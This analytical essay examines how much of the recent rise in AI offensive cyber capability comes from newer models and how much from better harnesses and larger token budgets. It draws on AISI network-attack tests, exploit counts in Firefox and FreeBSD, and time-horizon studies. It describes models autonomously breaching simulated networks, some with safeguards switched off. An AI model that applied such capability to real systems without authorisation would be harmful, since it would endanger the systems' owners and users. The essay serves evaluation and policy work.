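A skilled attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, but also needs a working exploit for it. The 271 Firefox bugs are poor evidence of the ability to write exploits. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, mostly because of predictable crash symptoms, and it generally doesn't build exploits to check. One such bug is rarely enough to take over the browser, because an attacker must usually chain several to get through its layers of defence. Some of the bugs Mozilla described are sandbox escapes, which help only an attacker who has already broken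 into the sandboxed part of the browser.

Anthropic's exploit tests are more relevant to skilled attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's attempts on Firefox cost about $4,000, or $2,000 for each of its two exploits. Mythos Preview's 181 exploits are a large increase over two, even allowing for the test's limitations.

But these tests compare models working alone, and a skilled attacker's best alternative to Mythos Preview is an older model guided by an expert. A security company had already produced a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw by guiding Opus 4.6, so for attackers with similar expertise, Mythos Preview's uplift on that flaw was that they no longer had to guide the model. Having experts attack the same harder targets with each model, under the same time limit, would show more clearly how much Mythos Preview adds there.

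The discovery counts provide almost no evidence about novices, since experts built Mozilla's harness and experts judged the reports at curl. The radare2 case is slightly more relevant because pancake started a very productive search with hardly any effort. He enrolled by asking a coding agent to fill in Anthropic's form, and Anthropic supplied and ran the harness. Making sense of the results still took an expert many hours. The service also sends its reports privately to a project's maintainers, so a novice attacker would need to get a comparable harness elsewhere. The overnight exploits by Anthropic's own engineers remain better evidence about novices, even though those engineers know the model well.

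Wiblin questions whether uplift is the right thing to measure. He argues that society's response should depend on how capable AI has become in absolute terms, and that it matters little how much of that capability is due to Mythos. This is persuasive for deciding how quickly to patch software, because the patches are just as urgent if several models can find the flaws. It is less persuasive for deciding whether to restrict a particular model, because a restriction mostly inconveniences defenders if attackers can get similar results elsewhere.

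### What an announcement needs to disclose

To support a claim of uplift, the announcement of a discovery should include:

- what the best available alternative found in the same version of the code for the same money
- which models ran, in which version of the harness, and when either changed
- the cost of all the runs, including searches of other targets that found nothing
- how many people worked on the search and the fixes, and for how long
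- why they chose the target, how large it is, and which tools had already searched it and for how long
- how many findings were real, new, accepted by the maintainers as vulnerabilities, and fixed, with a definition of what counts as one finding
- the dates of discovery as well as the dates of the fixes
- who ran the search, and who else can get the same model and harness

Mozilla reported the sources and severity of its bugs well, but published no costs and no results from an alternative approach. Anthropic's dashboard gives unusual detail on the stages between a candidate vulnerability and a patch, but doesn't separate results by model. Fort documents the searches that preceded AISLE's, but gives almost no detail about how AISLE ran its own.

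A comparison with the older model is the most expensive evidence to supply, but a sample of files would be enough. Mozilla says that swapping models in its harness is trivial. It could run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the current harness, with the same budget, on a few hundred random files from the last version of Firefox before the April fixes. Opus 4.6 was already in use by February, so it can't have memorised those fixes. If it found nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview, most of April's increase came from the harness, the spending and the people. If it found only a few, Mozilla would have good evidence that the new model caused most of the increase.

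## How attribution changes forecasts of cyber capability

Forecasts of AI cyber capability often extrapolate from the best published score at each date. The latest score usually comes from a newer model in a better harness with a larger budget than the one before it, so the trend combines all three gains. These gains need not continue together, because a company can stop releasing models while outsiders keep improving harnesses, and budgets grow only as long as someone is willing to fund them.

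### Splitting a trend

To separate the gains, a tester can keep a second series in which each new model runs in the same harness on the same budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best reported score rises by 1.4 log-odds units a year and the fixed-harness series rises by 1.0. The remaining 0.4 then comes from better harnesses and larger budgets. If the best agent now solves 20% of the tasks, the forecast depends on which gains continue:

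| What continues | Success rate after two years | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All gains | 80% | 12 months |
| Model gains only | 65% | 17 months |
| Harness and budget gains only | 36% | 42 months |

All three forecasts fit the same past scores, but the forecast in the last row may be too high because the 0.4 includes any interaction between harness and model. If the better harnesses helped mainly because newer models could use them, those gains would shrink once new models stopped coming out.

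Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, show how large this problem can be. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network and a second one. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, which summarizes the results, the best model at the start of that period completed fewer than 2 steps on average. Opus 4.6, at the end, completed 9.8 on the standard budget and 15.6 on a larger one.

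If the change of model is counted first, newer models added about 8 steps and the larger budget added about 6. But Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o, the oldest model, stopped improving long before it reached the standard limit of 10 million tokens, so a larger budget would have added almost nothing. If the budget increase is counted first, the newer models therefore get credit for nearly all of the 14 additional steps.

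### Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached a level that the trend would have reached around November, which put it about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

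The index mostly measures exploitation. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two of the benchmarks behind Mythos Preview's jump, the model receives a description of a known vulnerability and must write an exploit for it, so these benchmarks can't support a forecast of how many unknown flaws AI will find. The closest to a discovery test that Epoch found was Anthropic's private set of OSS-Fuzz tasks, which Epoch did not include in the index. On those tasks, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Mythos 5 did so 80% of the time.

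The scores also come from different harnesses and numbers of attempts. Most count single attempts, but Anthropic's benchmark of financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain allows 8, and OpenAI's simulated networks allow 16. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score 10% with one attempt and 81% with 16 independent attempts. These differences have little effect on the trend if every model on a benchmark is tested the same way, because the index can treat that benchmark as easier. They distort the trend if the harness or number of attempts changes partway through. OpenAI rebuilt its set of hacking puzzles between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch sensibly kept the old and new results separate. The 7 months therefore describe a lead by published agents, though the model probably caused most of it, given the size of the jump on several benchmarks.

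A model can improve without changing its name. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and failed on a second network, Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A forecast that counts only named releases would miss this improvement.

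### Time horizons

A *time horizon* measures a model's capability as the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a given probability. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a June 2025 estimate of 6 minutes for the best models at 50% success, doubling roughly every 5 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study by the research firm Lyptus, which estimates a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex and a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

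The two growth rates agree well, but the horizons differ widely. Going from 6 minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, and only eight months separate the June estimate from the release of those two models. Joining the figures into one trend would give a doubling time of less than two months. Peters gave the models a single shot at each task, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens, so much of the apparent progress probably comes from how the researchers ran the tests.

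A larger token budget can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon without any change to the model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's doubling rate. This somewhat overstates the effect of the budget, because only the failures were rerun, while lucky successes stayed in the count.

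AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a stricter standard of 80% success. AISI's estimates use a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend on a single release.

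Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above that trend, but AISI's tasks are too short to show how far. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. AISI considers it unclear whether the two models mark a faster trend or an isolated jump. The difference matters to a forecast because a one-off jump of 7 months brings every later date forward by 7 months, while a faster trend brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

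A fixed token limit can also make progress look slower than it is. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes an AISI analysis of 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, in which the number of tokens an agent needed rose as a power law with the time the task takes a human. As models become able to handle longer tasks, the same limit cuts off more of their attempts.

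### Why a score is not an upper limit

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models on security tasks, studied the effect of larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the higher limit cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so a serious attacker could afford to spend much more.

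McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether performance was levelling off at the limit. Their measure, in simplified notation, is

g = (y(L) − y(L/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where L is the token limit and y is the success rate reached by a given number of tokens. The result is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, judged from the last doubling before the limit. They treated anything below 1 point as a plateau. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles with a limit of 50 million tokens, all ten models were still above that threshold. None of those scores is an upper limit on what the model could do, even in the same harness.

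The gains can't continue at that rate forever, because each equal increase in the success rate takes twice as many tokens as the last. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, then rose as runs continued after a fatal mistake. An attacker with one valuable target might still pay for the expensive attempts.

The choice of harness leaves more room above the score. For a given model, set of tasks and budget,

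success in the best harness ≥ success in the tested harness

so a test with one harness gives a lower bound, apart from random error. A success shows that the model can do the task. A failure shows only that it didn't do it in that harness on that budget.

Evaluators try to close the gap by giving the model better conditions, which is called elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple harness with large budgets. When a run grew too long, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. AISI has also tested models with their safeguards off. Trying several harnesses would tighten the bound, but each one requires another set of runs, and nobody can test harnesses that haven't been written yet.

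Some of these conditions can raise a score above what the model would achieve in other settings. In the security tests of McFadyen and colleagues, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. An attacker often gets similar feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but someone searching for logic flaws usually doesn't. AISI's networks also lacked active defenders. The lower bound therefore applies to the tasks in the test, and a model might do worse against a well-defended company.

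Keeping an old harness makes scores comparable across years, but it can understate what newer models can do. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs on the same total budget, using five non-security benchmarks. Splitting the budget helped newer models less on all five, and on difficult mathematics problems three recent models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A harness designed around many short attempts may have suited the models of early 2025 but would limit later models.

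Suppose that in the invented example the models improved by 1.2 units a year, but the old harness revealed only 1.0. The forecaster would wrongly credit the missing 0.2 to harnesses and budgets, and expect too little from the next release. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. An evaluator who adopts a new harness could also run the previous year's models in it to measure how much of the next rise comes from the new harness.

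### If models drive the gains

If most progress comes from models, capability arrives with particular releases, and holding back a release delays that capability for everyone without access to the model. The newest AISI results are consistent with this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved it in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

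Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. The head start makes the 12 successes weaker evidence about real networks, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol still suggests a large improvement in the model.

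Breaking into a network is a different task from finding flaws in source code. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to measuring discovery, using 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. On the same version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a difference far too large to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that the older model had missed, including one in a widely used database. Some of the challenges can be solved with a known flaw, so the 86 is not a count of discoveries.

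OpenAI's safety policy treats capability as a property of the model. One way a model can reach the policy's "Critical" level is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra in August after the model showed critical hacking abilities in testing. Days later, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the older model that refuses fewer security requests.

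How long such a restriction preserves an advantage depends on how soon others catch up. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, did about as well on three new networks as Mythos 5, released five months earlier in June. A rival's closed model could end the advantage sooner, although its owner could still monitor and block users.

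### If harnesses drive the gains

If harnesses matter more than models, models that are already public have capabilities nobody has used yet, and those capabilities spread as harness code is shared. Restricting the next model would then protect much less, because people can copy a published harness immediately, run it with whatever model they have, and keep it after its author takes it down.

Some of this unused capability certainly exists. Playbooks written with stronger models helped smaller ones, and Wang and colleagues have published their research materials. Provos's IronCurtain, which works with open-weight models, is also public. A larger token budget can reveal unused capability too. GPT-5.3 Codex had a longer horizon with 10 million tokens, so when it was released it could already do tasks that the standard test had counted as failures.

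Rules based on a model's capability at release can become outdated, because a model that falls short of a threshold in June may cross it in December with a better harness. A company can retest a closed model and tighten access, but for an open-weight model the remaining defence is to fix vulnerable software faster.

There is less evidence that public harnesses will keep producing large gains with the strongest models. These models gained little from elaborate harnesses on general software tasks, and on SecPRBench a newer model improved results more than a specialised harness did. Some of the harness gains in weaker models may also have come from fixing bad settings, which can be done only once.

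### When the harness needs a good enough model

The results on simulated networks best fit a mixed case, in which a better harness or larger budget helps only above some minimum level of model ability. GPT-4o could not make use of more tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off on The Last Ones, apparently at the limit of its ability. Opus 4.6 kept improving. Low prices do not remove the limit on weaker models. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 71 DeepSeek runs would cost about as much as one Opus run. But DeepSeek did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5 on average, and repeating an attack that always stalls at the same step gains nothing.

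Research outside security suggests that extra computing at run time can only partly replace a better model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a 10-fold cut in the computing used to train a model requires about 25 times as much computing to run it. Larger models also gain more from each additional token on hard, long tasks, which matter most for serious attacks.

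In the mixed case, a new model can make several existing harnesses useful at once. Restricting access to the model delays this effect, but harness developers keep working, and the first open-weight model above the minimum capability can use everything they have published. In the invented example, five months of harness and budget gains add 0.17 log-odds units, which would raise a 20% success rate only to 23%. The increase would be larger if developers had been building for the stronger model and an open-weight model then became able to use their work.

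Forecasters need to know how capable a model must be before a better harness helps it find vulnerabilities, and existing tests don't show this. AISI and Irregular say they cannot precisely separate the contributions of model and harness even in their own results. A useful experiment would run the best public harness from each year with models from several years, on the same unfamiliar code and at several budgets. If old models improved steadily with newer harnesses, capability would probably keep growing even without new model releases. If only models from a certain generation onward improved, the date when open-weight models reach that generation would be a better basis for planning than the slope of the best published scores.
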